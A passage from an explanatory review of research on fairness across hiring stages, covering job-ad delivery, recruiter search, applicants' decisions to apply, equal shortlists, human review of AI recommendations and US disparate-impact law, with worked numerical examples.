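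Only four recruiters provided the human scores. Their scores for an applicant's later answers had correlations above 0.8 with their score for the first, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. They seem to have formed an impression early and kept it. Other recruiters might do better or have different biases. In an earlier field experiment by Avery and co-authors, evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when the evaluators could see the applicants' AI scores.

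*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found the opposite on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched a CV database by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from AI matching alone, and more deliberation by recruiters made the results fairer. The type of input may partly explain the difference. The interview tool had no access to résumés, so career gaps, job titles and college names could affect its scores only if applicants mentioned them. Software that matches CVs to jobs has little information beyond such details.

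## Who is missing before screening begins

Most of the evidence so far covers people who had already applied for a job, so it can't show how many qualified people never applied. If a group makes up 20% of qualified workers but only 13% of applicants, even a perfect screen will produce a shortlist that underrepresents the group.

### Dividing the loss between stages

The loss at each stage is easiest to compare using odds. A group that makes up 20% of qualified workers has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. At each later stage, the odds are multiplied by the group's relative rate, which is its rate of getting through that stage divided by everyone else's:

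odds among hires = odds among qualified workers × relative rate of applying × relative rate of passing the screen × relative rate of being hired after interview

Suppose the three relative rates are 0.6, 0.85 and 1.1.

| | Relative rate | Odds | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified workers | | 0.250 | 20.0% |
| Applicants | 0.60 | 0.150 | 13.0% |
| Passed the screen | 0.85 | 0.128 | 11.3% |
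| Hired | 1.10 | 0.140 | 12.3% |

Most of the loss here comes before the screen. An employer that switched to a screen that passed both groups at the same rate would raise the underrepresented group's share of hires from 12.3% to 14.2%. If the employer instead kept its current screen and got the group to apply at the same rate as everyone else, the share would rise to 18.9%.

Application rates and screening pass rates should count only qualified people, but employers' records usually count every applicant. If many unqualified members of a group apply, the application rate for the group's qualified members looks higher than it is, and their pass rate looks lower. Screening can then be blamed for losing qualified people who never applied. The number of qualified people in a group is also hard to find, since nobody keeps a register of who could do a given job.

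### Who sees the advertisement

An employer that advertises online chooses whom its advertisement may reach, but the platform decides who in that audience sees it. This second step, ad delivery, can favor one group even if the employer has no preference. On Meta's platforms, which include Facebook, advertisers compete in an auction for each chance to show a user an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

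total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. Suppose a job ad has a bid of $2 and a quality score of 0.01, and Meta predicts a 3% chance that a certain man will click and a 2.5% chance that a certain woman will. The ad is worth 0.07 in the man's auction and 0.06 in the woman's. If the best rival ad is worth 0.065 in both, only the man sees the job ad.

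Competition among advertisers can have the same effect. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker of a gender-neutral ad for careers in science and technology. More men than women saw the ad because other advertisers had driven up the price of reaching women. The paper also notes that groups may differ in how often they respond to an ad, in which case showing it to everyone equally would bring fewer clicks for the same money.

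*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes a 2015 study in which women saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs than men did. It also describes a 2021 audit, which found that a platform's own optimization could reproduce gender gaps between occupations whatever audience the advertiser chose.

More recently, the campaign group Global Witness tested job ads on Facebook in six countries. The television station KVIA reports that ads for mechanics went mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users, according to the legal site MediaLaws. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the French watchdog reached a similar conclusion that October, which Meta rejected. The Dutch ruling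 depended partly on Meta's failure to prove that its algorithm did not discriminate, so it doesn't show how many women missed a job they would have applied for.

In the United States, Meta agreed in 2022 to balance the delivery of housing ads by race and sex. Its system for doing this adjusts an ad's bids while the ad is running, and Meta later extended it voluntarily to job ads. Imana and colleagues tested the system with an ad for a hair product, which they expected Meta to show mainly to Black women. They ran the ad with no special label and then labeled it as housing, employment or credit. Based on their other tests, they estimated that a balanced audience would be about 42% Black.

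| Label | Black share of ad views |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |

The balancing system worked for housing, where the settlement binds Meta, but did little under the employment label. The researchers advertised a hair product because Meta requires advertisers to declare job ads, so they could not have compared a declared job ad with an undeclared one. The evidence is limited because they ran each version only three times and Meta may treat real job ads differently.

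Balancing also reduced the number of people reached by about 10% on average across 36 pairs of ads labeled as housing or left unlabeled. In four of six comparisons using the hair ad, both groups saw it less. An employer could therefore get a relative rate close to 1 while reaching fewer qualified people from every group.

Corpus and Koenecke tried another solution with a state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google. The ads had reached too many users whom Google labeled male, so the researchers split the budget between campaigns. They designed the split to target users by label while still reaching those whose sex Google couldn't infer, because Google doesn't let advertisers target that group. This reduced the skew. American employers can't easily do the same because the platforms don't let them target job ads by sex.

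All of these studies measure who saw an ad. The effect on applications could be smaller, because a platform that predicts clicks well will mostly skip people who were unlikely to respond, and because people also hear about jobs in other ways.

### Recruiters' searches and recommendations

Recruiters find some candidates by searching CV databases, and software can exclude people at this stage before they know the job exists. The Danish study *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* measured this kind of selection and found that recruiters' own searches were fairer to women than AI matching. It covers 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters contacted an average of 23 people per vacancy from a database of more than 180,000 CVs.

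When recruiters searched by hand, women's chance of being contacted was 0.81 times men's. The ratio was 0.85 when recruiters looked at Jobindex's recommendations before running their own searches. Recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, so the difference may reflect the kinds of vacancies involved. If Jobindex had contacted the people its software ranked highest, the ratio would have been 0.70.

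These ratios compare all the women in the database with all the men, whatever their occupations. Even fair searches would have favored men if more of the vacancies were in male-dominated fields. But recruiters also contacted men at a higher rate within about 85% of the 87 job categories compared. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters, so the gap probably comes from other details in the CVs or from the search terms. The study did not measure who was best qualified.

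*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* also cites research on another platform, where people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer messages from recruiters than other citizens.

Galdón-Clavell audited a similar system at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Staff search a commercial database, which has filters for sex and age, and draw up shortlists for employers. The data contain about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so the system looks fair overall, but there were large gaps in some parts of it. For full-time jobs, staff shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, an impact ratio of 0.76. There was no such gap for part-time jobs.

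In real estate and architecture, the loss can be roughly divided between stages. Women were 27% of the candidates matched to vacancies and 14.6% of those shortlisted. The audit puts their share on the platform 26 points below their share of the sector's workers in Barcelona, which implies that they were about 53% of those workers. The ratio of women to men therefore fell from 1.13 to 0.37 before shortlisting, a relative rate of 0.33, and then to 0.17 at shortlisting, a relative rate of 0.46. Both losses are large, but the earlier one is larger. However, the audit matched its sectors to official statistics only approximately, and the workers counted in this sector may include many estate agents who couldn't do an architect's job. With a more suitable benchmark, the earlier loss could be much smaller.

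The audit also found no candidates aged 55 or over, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's labor force. A count of exactly zero suggests that someone may have removed their records from the data, a possibility Galdón-Clavell raises. If they really were missing from the platform, an audit of pass rates would not have revealed it, because a group with no applicants has no pass rate.

### Referrals and networks

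About half of American job seekers find work through personal networks, according to *Getting Hired* (Petersen, Saporta and Seidel, 2004). Networks affect who hears about a job, and employers can use recruitment channels to keep people out. The paper mentions an employer that advertised in Polish-language newspapers to avoid Black applicants.

A referral can also help someone who has already applied. An earlier study by the same researchers examined about 35,000 applicants to a technology company between 1985 and 1994. Black and Hispanic applicants did much worse than white applicants of the same age and education, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for access to job networks. Referred applicants may have been better suited to the jobs, or the company may have favored people with contacts. If it did, a referral works much like a proxy feature, and adjusting for it explains how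 the company excluded Black and Hispanic applicants but does not show that the exclusion was fair.

Recruiters' networks may also affect who applies. *Search Committee Diversity and Applicant Pool Representation of Women and Underrepresented Minorities* (Kazmi, Spitzmueller and colleagues, 2021) examines 156 faculty searches at a large American university, which drew 13,750 applications. Searches led by a woman attracted 23% more female applicants than those led by a man, after adjusting for field and other factors. Searches led by someone from an underrepresented minority attracted more than twice as many minority applicants as other searches.

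Kazmi and colleagues argue that people tend to know others like themselves and tell them about jobs. But only 17 of the committee chairs were from underrepresented minorities, and the university did not choose its chairs at random. A department that appoints a minority chair may appeal to minority applicants for other reasons. Academic hiring also relies on personal contacts more than most hiring does, so the effect is probably smaller for jobs such as warehouse work.

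### Wording and requirements

Some job advertisements exclude people openly. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) examined 332,044 advertisements on an Indian government job portal and found an explicit gender preference in about 2% of them. Subtler wording may also matter. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026) cites a 2011 article by Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, who argued that gendered wording in advertisements helps sustain inequality. Even if such wording makes a job less attractive to women, it could have little effect on how many qualified women apply.

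Unnecessary requirements could have a larger effect. Employers in the *Hidden Workers* survey often hired people who didn't meet every requirement in their postings. People who lacked a requirement and took the posting literally would have ruled themselves out of jobs they could have got. This would create a gap between groups if one group's members were less likely to have the listed credentials, or less willing to apply without them. Suppose 60% of the qualified people in group A meet every requirement and 80% of the rest apply anyway, while the figures for group B are 50% and 50%. If everyone who meets the requirements applies, 92% of the qualified people in A and 75% of those in B apply, a relative rate of 0.82 before any screening.

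### Deciding whether to apply

Someone who knows about a job still has to decide that it is worth applying for. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, use a simple model in which a person applies if:

chance of getting the job × value of the job − cost of applying ≥ value of the alternatives

Suppose a job would be worth $20,000 to someone with no better alternative, and applying takes effort worth $300. With a 2% chance of getting the job, the application has an expected net value of $100 (2% of $20,000, minus $300), so they apply. If they expect a biased screen to halve their chance, the value falls to −$100 and they don't apply. Expecting bias can therefore keep people out of the applicant pool before any screening happens, even if the screen is unbiased.

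Avery and colleagues tested this with 726 people who had expressed interest in a real web-developer job in the United States. They invited everyone to a written online interview and randomly told them that either AI or a hiring team would evaluate it. Among those told that a hiring team would evaluate their answers, 52% of women and 60% of men completed the interview. Telling people that AI would evaluate them raised women's completion rate by 18 percentage points and lowered men's by 13. In a separate survey of 129 technology workers, women expected less bias from AI than from people, while men expected no difference.

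These are large effects, but only about 170 of the applicants were women. A later, larger experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues, the study in which AI scored women higher than recruiters did, did not find the same pattern. The researchers randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for three technology jobs to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live video call, 68% took part. Of those asked to complete a recorded interview, in which applicants answer set questions with no interviewer present, only 40% did.

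Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, although both groups had confirmed their interest at the same rate. There was no similar gap by race. Telling applicants that AI would score the interview lowered completion by 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and the researchers found no sign that any version of the recorded interview appealed more to one sex. The two experiments differed in the jobs, the interview format and the year, any of which might explain their conflicting results. Together they give little reason to expect that announcing AI evaluation will reliably attract or deter women.

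The recorded interview also deterred strong applicants. Among people whose résumés scored in the top tenth, 92% confirmed their interest by clicking the link, but only 44% completed a recorded interview. In a follow-up survey of 606 people with relevant skills, those shown an invitation to a recorded interview rated the process as less fair than those shown an invitation to a live one, and thought the employer had invited more people.

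The 5.1-point gap seems small compared with the drop from 85% to 40%, but it compounds any gap at the next stage. The overall rates imply that about 37% of women and 42% of men completed the interview, a ratio of 0.88. On the recruiters' shortlist, women's selection rate was 0.85 times men's. Both ratios are above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but their product is 0.75, so an audit that checked each stage separately would miss the combined loss. With the AI shortlist, which favored women, the product would be about 1.4.

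### Fairer screens can attract more applicants

The best evidence that screening affects who applies comes from a reform of public hiring in Brazil that did not involve software. The country's 1988 constitution required public employers to hire impartially. Federal agencies responded quickly, often by using written exams that hid candidates' names, while state governments took much longer. In *Designing Gender Equity*, Mocanu (2023) compared hiring for the same occupations at the two levels.

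The reform raised women's application rates relative to men's by about one percentage point and cut the gender gap in hiring rates by about 44%. Mocanu calculates that the change in who applied was 40% larger than the change in whom employers chose. Private employers may see a smaller response because most applicants outside Brazil's public sector know little about how an employer will screen them, while applicants within it could read the exam rules in the job announcement.

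Rejection can also discourage people from trying again. *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence* (Bapna, Benson and Funk, 2021) describes an experiment with people whom a staffing company had turned down. Women were less likely than men to apply for later positions, but the gap nearly disappeared when the company gave no reason or said applicants were a poor fit, instead of saying they were not good enough. The standard automated rejection, which gives no reason, may therefore widen the gender gap less than one that criticizes the applicant's quality.

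### The pipeline argument

Employers that hire few people from a group often say that too few of them apply. Some studies of complete applicant pools support this "pipeline argument" for women. Petersen and colleagues describe two studies of a large bank by Fernandez and co-authors. One found that women were at no disadvantage in getting an offer for an entry-level job, for which 66% of applicants were women. The other found a small female advantage across a wider set of jobs with equal numbers of male and female applicants. Petersen and colleagues' own study of the technology company, where only a quarter of applicants were women, found no difference by sex.

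*Getting Hired* examines a large service organization in California that had 6,421 applicants and made 387 hires in 1993 and 1994. It hired 6.2% of the women and 5.1% of the men, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the occupations people had applied for. The chance of being hired did differ by race. If a white applicant had a 5% chance, a similar Black applicant had about a 3.7% chance and a similar Hispanic man about 1.3%.

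Any shortage of women in particular jobs at these three employers therefore probably arose before the hiring decision. That conclusion doesn't extend to race, and the studies are decades old and mostly concern human decisions. The pipeline argument also can't explain gaps among people who did apply, such as those in the pymetrics records.

When few people from a group apply, the screen may be part of the reason, even if it passes every group at the same rate. The Brazilian reform shows that people may decide not to apply because of how an employer selects candidates. Kazmi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that evaluators undervalue women and minority candidates when few of them apply.

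Two groups can also have equal pass rates when one is held to a higher standard. Suppose groups A and B each contain 400 potential applicants, half of them qualified. Everyone in A applies. People in B expect to be treated badly, so only 100 apply, most of them strong.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Of these, qualified | 200 | 90 |
| Passed the screen | 200 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
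| Of these, qualified | 160 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 40 (20%) | 40 (44%) |

The impact ratio is 1.0, but a qualified applicant from B is more than twice as likely to be rejected as one from A. A fair screen would have passed a larger share of applicants from B than from A, because a larger share of them were qualified. An employer that saw only the pass rates would conclude that its screen was fair and that B had a pipeline problem.

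If two groups pass at the same rate but one then does better in the job, the employer may have held that group to a higher standard. In this example, everyone who passes from B is qualified, compared with 80% of those who pass from A. Petersen and colleagues found this pattern among the women hired in California. On a seven-point scale, supervisors rated them about a third of a point higher than men after one month and half a point higher after six. If those ratings were fair, the organization should have hired more women than it did. But four-fifths of its applicants were women, and supervisors in such a workplace may have favored them. Black employees got lower ratings than white employees, which could reflect their performance or their supervisors' bias.

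### When the screen gets the blame

The opposite mistake is to blame a screen for a gap that was already in its applicant pool. In the California case, for example, men were hired at 0.82 times the rate of women overall, close to the four-fifths threshold. But men more often applied for jobs with fewer openings per applicant, and the disadvantage disappeared among people applying for the same kinds of jobs. Changing how the organization judged applicants would therefore not have fixed the gap.

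The Barcelona data may contain a similar effect. Staff shortlisted candidates with degrees or other higher qualifications about 40% less often than those who had only finished high school, perhaps because many of the vacancies were for entry-level work. Women made up about 60% of candidates in several of the higher-education categories but only 37% of those with a basic secondary certificate. Some of the gap between men and women could therefore come from candidates not matching the vacancies. Galdón-Clavell couldn't check this because the data don't cover candidates' skills or experience.

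## Whether a more balanced shortlist changes who is hired

Many employers try to diversify their workforce through rules about whom they interview. Since 2003, the National Football League's Rooney Rule has required teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head-coaching jobs. By 2023, 56% of S&P 500 companies reported a similar policy for senior positions, according to Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues in *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles*. Screening software makes it easy to apply such a rule to every vacancy. But someone still chooses whom to hire from the shortlist, and that choice can undo much of the rule's effect even if nobody is biased.

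### How stages combine

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) work out in *Fair Pipelines* when fairness at each stage carries through to the end. Among people who could do the job well, a group's relative rate of being hired is its relative rate of getting an interview multiplied by its relative rate of getting the job after one, as in the earlier breakdown of the hiring funnel.

In an example from the paper, 90 people from a majority group and 10 from a minority group apply, with equal shares qualified. The employer interviews 20 people and hires two. If the screen favors minority applicants by a factor of three, 15 majority and 5 minority applicants get interviews, which raises the minority share of interviews from 10% to 25%. If the manager then favors majority candidates by a factor of three, the expected hires are 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority candidates, the same 90:10 split as among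 the applicants despite the larger minority share of interviews.

The multiplication works only if "qualified" means the same thing at both stages. Suppose 100 people in each of groups A and B could do the job well. Of these, 90 in A have a strong résumé but only 60 in B do, because fewer people in B had help writing one. The screen passes 80% of the strong résumés in each group and none of the others, so 72 people from A and 48 from B get interviews. The manager hires half of the interviewees from each group. An audit of either stage by its own standard would find equal treatment, but a capable applicant has a 36% chance of a job in A and a 24% chance in B.

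Dwork and Ilvento (2018) conclude in *Fairness Under Composition* that testing the parts of a system separately can't establish that the whole is fair. It also can't establish that the whole is unfair, because parts that look unfair in isolation can sometimes combine into a fair system.

The problem is worse when a later stage compares the selected people with each other. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, imagine a company that hires teams and later promotes one person from each. Minority employees will rarely be promoted if the company usually teams them with a more qualified majority colleague, perhaps as a mentor. This can happen even if the company hired everyone fairly and always promotes the best performer. The paper proves that two stages are enough to produce an arbitrarily large gap between similar people.

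### Correcting the whole sequence

An employer that can't replace its tests may still be able to change who moves on after each one. In *Multi Stage Screening*, Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022) look for the best way to do this while applying equal opportunity to the whole process, so that qualified people in every group have the same chance of reaching the final interview.

In one of the paper's examples, a screen passes every qualified applicant from group A but only 80% of those from group B, along with half the unqualified applicants in each group. The employer could randomly drop a fifth of the applicants who passed from A, or let everyone from B through. The table is for 100 applicants in each group, half of them qualified.

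| | Qualified interviewees, A and B | Unqualified interviewees | Qualified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview everyone who passes | 50 and 40 | 50 | 64% |
| Drop a fifth of A's passes | 40 and 40 | 45 | 64% |
| Let everyone from B through | 50 and 50 | 75 | 57% |

Dropping people from A requires 50 fewer interviews than letting everyone from B through, but it makes the screen fair by rejecting another ten qualified applicants and helps nobody in B. Letting everyone from B through rejects no qualified applicant. Both options satisfy equal opportunity, so that criterion alone can't determine which is better.

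Both fixes also treat applicants differently by group, which can be illegal. Blum and colleagues show, though, that the best fair policy that ignores group membership may have to bypass the tests altogether. In *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*, Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019) prove that when tests are noisier for one group, an employer can't get the same outcomes for both groups by giving them the same number of tests and applying the same decision rule. All these corrections also require pass rates for qualified people, which employers rarely know.

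### Equal shortlists and the manager's choice

A simpler rule is to shortlist equal numbers of men and women, whatever their shares of the applicants. Parasurama and Ipeirotis modeled this rule for an applicant pool with more men than women, where the two groups are equally good. A screening model scores everyone, and the employer shortlists the top-scoring men and women in equal numbers. A hiring manager then scores the shortlisted candidates and hires those above a single cutoff, regardless of sex. The result depends heavily on the correlation between the model's scores and the manager's.

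Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, and the employer shortlists 50 of each and hires ten people. The shortlist takes the top 7% of men but the top 17% of women, so the shortlisted men's screening scores are about 0.41 standard deviations higher on average. If the manager's scores match the screen's exactly, the manager hires the ten people with the highest screening scores, on average seven men and three women, the same as without the balanced shortlist. If the manager's scores are unrelated to the screen's, the men's advantage disappears and the manager hires five of each on average. If the correlation is 0.43, the men keep an advantage of about 0.18 standard deviations in the manager's scores, and the manager hires between five and seven men on average.

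An unbiased manager can hire mostly men from a balanced shortlist, so an employer that compares only the shortlist with the hires might wrongly accuse the manager of discrimination.

To estimate the effect at real companies, Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 openings at eight American technology firms. The records show only who advanced, so they trained two language models to predict decisions from the résumé and job description, one for screening decisions and one for managers' decisions after the first interview. The correlation between the two models' scores averaged 0.43. They then simulated an equal shortlist for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. The table gives women's share at each stage.

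| Type of job | Applicants | Shortlist | After first interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Product and design | 33% | 50% | 43% |
| Legal and public relations | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| Finance and accounting | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Customer service and account management | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| All jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |

Women's share in the model stays at 31% without the rule and rises by ten points with it, about half of what parity would require. The researchers call the improvement modest and point to engineering, which ends up furthest from parity. But engineering also has the largest gain, with women's share rising by more than half.

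The correlation seems to matter less in these data than in the theory. It averaged 0.49 in finance and 0.35 in legal and public relations. Women made up 35% of applicants in both, so the rule should have worked noticeably better in the latter, but the results are almost the same. In a regression across 254 postings, a higher correlation goes with fewer women after the first interview, but the estimated difference between correlations of 0.35 and 0.49 is only about three percentage points.

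The simulation may also understate what an equal shortlist can do. It infers managers' opinions from résumés, but a real manager learns things in an interview that aren't on a résumé. That would make the manager's scores less correlated with the screen's, and the rule works best when that correlation is low. On the other hand, the simulation assumes that managers remain unbiased and don't react to the rule. Some might take the rule as a sign that the women on the shortlist are weaker.

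A diversity rule can fail when managers have no reason to cooperate, as happened at Facebook. *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2023), an earlier draft of the study, describes a points system that the company introduced in 2016. Recruiters got one point for each candidate hired and a bonus point if that person added diversity. The managers and engineers who made the decisions got no such incentive and turned down many of the candidates who would have earned recruiters the bonus. Many recruiters went back to their usual methods. Software would have kept following the rule, but that alone wouldn't have changed the managers' decisions.

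### Choosing people the manager would miss

The theory suggests using a screening model that predicts job performance well but favors different candidates than the manager does. By measuring different strengths, such a screen can find good candidates the manager would have overlooked, whereas a screen that repeats the manager's opinion adds no information. In the theoretical model, if the accuracy of both scores is fixed, a lower correlation between them generally improves both the quality and the diversity of hires. Training a screen on managers' past decisions raises the correlation because the software learns to reproduce their judgments.

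Parasurama and Ipeirotis tested a version of this idea that they call complementary equal selection. It predicts how the manager would score each applicant, then shortlists equal numbers of men and women with high screening scores while keeping the two groups' predicted manager scores as close as possible. The women on the shortlist therefore don't start at a disadvantage with the manager.

The researchers compared seven screening rules in simulations that dropped the assumptions that managers are unbiased and that men and women are equally good:

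- **Complementary equal selection** led to the highest share of women among hires.
- **Ordinary equal selection**, and a version that minimized the gap in screening scores instead, led to fewer women.
- **Equalized odds and equal error rates** changed little compared with having no rule, because the predictions were already about as accurate for women as for men.
- **Demographic parity** slightly reduced women's share of hires. Recruiters at these firms had shortlisted women at a higher rate than men, and the rule removed that advantage.

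The complementary rule reduced the quality of hires only slightly, but the researchers had no data on job performance, so they generated the quality scores themselves. The rule could also narrow the gap by shortlisting men whom the manager would like less, so some strong male applicants might lose their places. No employer appears to have tested the rule on real hires.

### When paper credentials reveal less about one group

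Interviewing equal numbers of people from two groups of the same size can still lead to unequal hires. In Farajollahzadeh and colleagues' model, both groups are equally good, but the employer learns more about group A before the interview and more about group B during it.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, about 23 of whom are at least two standard deviations above average in quality. The firm interviews the 100 from each group who score highest on paper, learns exactly how good they are, and hires everyone who meets that standard. If the correlation between these scores and true quality is 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, the firm will hire about 19 of the 23 in A but only 13 of the 23 in B. Although the shortlist has equal numbers from each group, it leaves out 17% of the best people in A and 43% of those in B.

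The result depends on the assumption that paper scores are less informative about one group. The researchers base this partly on evidence that men's scores vary more than women's, which may not be true of a given employer's screen. If the scores were equally informative about both groups, interviewing equal numbers from each would lead to equal numbers of hires.

The model is one possible explanation for the Rooney Rule's poor record. Between 2015 and 2022, about a third of NFL head-coach interviews were with Black candidates, who got only 8 of the 56 jobs. But the analyses that Farajollahzadeh and colleagues cite also found that race was the most statistically significant difference between candidates who got jobs and those who didn't, so bias is still a plausible explanation.

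A rule at one employer can also affect hiring at another. Suppose a top firm starts interviewing more borderline candidates from group B and fewer from group A. A less prestigious firm no longer has to compete for the candidates from A whom the top firm passed over, so it may interview them instead of borderline candidates from B. The researchers found cases in which fewer people from B got jobs across the two firms combined, although strong candidates from both groups benefited.

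### Reviewers with a biased assistant

The models treat the manager's opinion as independent of the software, apart from any correlation between their scores. In practice, managers often see the software's recommendations. To test how this affects decisions, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) gave 528 people in the United States résumés for 16 jobs along with simulated AI recommendations. Each set of résumés had two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's aim.

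HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a study in which participants chose white and nonwhite candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or when its recommendations were neutral. When the AI favored one group, participants favored the same group, and when the bias was severe, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. Some followed biased recommendations even when they considered the AI's advice poor or unimportant.

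The experiment probably overstates how readily people would follow an AI's recommendations with real applicants. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by following the AI and had little other basis for choosing. The experiment doesn't show that people would pick a clearly weaker candidate because an AI recommended him.

Professional recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex corrected some of their software's imbalance. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* reports that under the software's ranking alone, women's chance of being contacted was 0.70 times men's. The figure was 0.79 among the people recruiters chose from the recommended list and 0.88 among those they found afterwards in their own searches. The study had no data on qualifications, so it can't show whether the recruiters' choices were more accurate.

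### Whether a fairer ranking changes choices

In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) asked 142 people to shortlist one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20. They designed the European and non-European candidates to be equally suitable. One ranking followed ratings of suitability, another usually put European candidates first, and a third usually put non-European candidates first. The impact ratio, which is the non-European shortlisting rate divided by the European one, was 0.88 for the first ranking, 0.78 for the second and 0.99 for the third.

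Ranking non-European candidates first therefore brought them roughly to parity, whereas ranking European candidates first gave European candidates an advantage. The order mattered most when participants relied heavily on it. In those conditions, the ratio was 0.59 with European candidates first and 0.98 with non-European candidates first. When participants looked further down the list, the ratio was close to 1 under either order.

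Names account for little of the remaining gap. Participants shortlisted non-European candidates with European education and experience 18% of the time, about as often as European candidates (17%). They shortlisted recent migrants only 12% of the time. The migrants' profiles listed foreign employers and colleges and used less common terms for the same work. Raters who saw the profiles without names or organizations also scored the migrants slightly lower, which suggests that the wording hurt them in a way that reordering the list of candidates can't fix.

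The participants were online workers, but other studies also suggest that a balanced list helps only sometimes. Parasurama and Ipeirotis' earlier draft describes an experiment in which a fairer ranking helped underrepresented candidates in some jobs but had less effect in jobs where people had strong gender preferences, such as helping someone move house. In another experiment, balancing the candidates corrected bias for some jobs but made no difference for urologists or nannies.

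A seminar abstract from LISER (2026), a research institute in Luxembourg, provides some early evidence from real hiring. It reports that human reviewers shortlisted migrants less often than natives with similar characteristics, and that introducing AI greatly expanded the shortlist and raised interview and hiring rates for both groups. This suggests that changing a shortlist can change who gets hired, but the abstract doesn't report whether the gap between migrants and natives narrowed.

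### What human review can correct

In one survey cited by the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer sees the software's recommendation first and has little time to question it. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, written by the researchers who ran the 528-person experiment, argues that rules requiring human review aren't enough because people can't reliably spot and correct the AI's bias.

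Better software may not solve this. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI, apparently because they paid less attention. Even a careful reviewer can't reconsider candidates the screen rejected if they see only those who passed.

Review is more likely to help when reviewers form their own opinions. In an experiment by Fabris, Rus and colleagues, participants made 22% of their choices from the bottom half of the list when they had to click to expand summaries, and 27% when they saw full profiles. Hiding the screening scores from managers should also help when a shortlist is balanced by gender. The women on it have lower scores on average, so a manager who sees and trusts the scores will tend to undo the balancing. An employer could measure its software's influence by withholding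 the recommendation for a random share of applications and comparing whom reviewers choose with and without it.

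## What lawsuits and mandatory audits have shown

Most of the records of deployed tools described so far came from companies that chose to share them. Courts can order companies to hand over data, and legislatures can require employers to publish some of it, so legal action could provide records that companies would not share voluntarily. In the United States, it has so far produced very few figures on whom the software rejected, although courts have issued many rulings on who may sue.

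One small case came close to showing that software had rejected qualified people. In 2022, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued iTutorGroup, which hired online English tutors, alleging that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One woman applied with her real birth date and was turned down, then sent the same application with a later birth date and got an interview. According to the EEOC, the software rejected more than 200 qualified American applicants. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000.

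That filter explicitly used age and sex. When a model relies on proxies for such traits, nobody can find the problem by reading a rule, so a lawsuit has to rely on statistics.

### The disparate-impact test

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, in which an employer applies the same practice to everyone but it excludes one group disproportionately and without good reason. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that people without them were doing well. Congress wrote the test into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. It has three steps:

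1. The applicants show that a particular practice has an adverse impact on their group.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would have met its needs with less impact.

At the first step, applicants must show a significant disparity, identify the specific practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). A gap in who works at the company is not enough. For example, a shortage of older employees would not count against the screen if it arose because few older people applied.

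Federal agencies issued the four-fifths rule in 1978, as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, as a rule of thumb for deciding which practices to examine. Under the guidelines, a gap too small to violate the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on very few people. Courts don't have to follow the rule and often give more weight to significance tests. Meeting the four-fifths threshold therefore doesn't show that a vendor's tool is lawful.

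The second step is about validity, or how well a score predicts job performance. A screen can be valid overall and still reject qualified people from one group more often than from another, so an employer could win at this step with a screen that fails equal opportunity.

Age discrimination claims are easier for employers to defend against. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the employer does not have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

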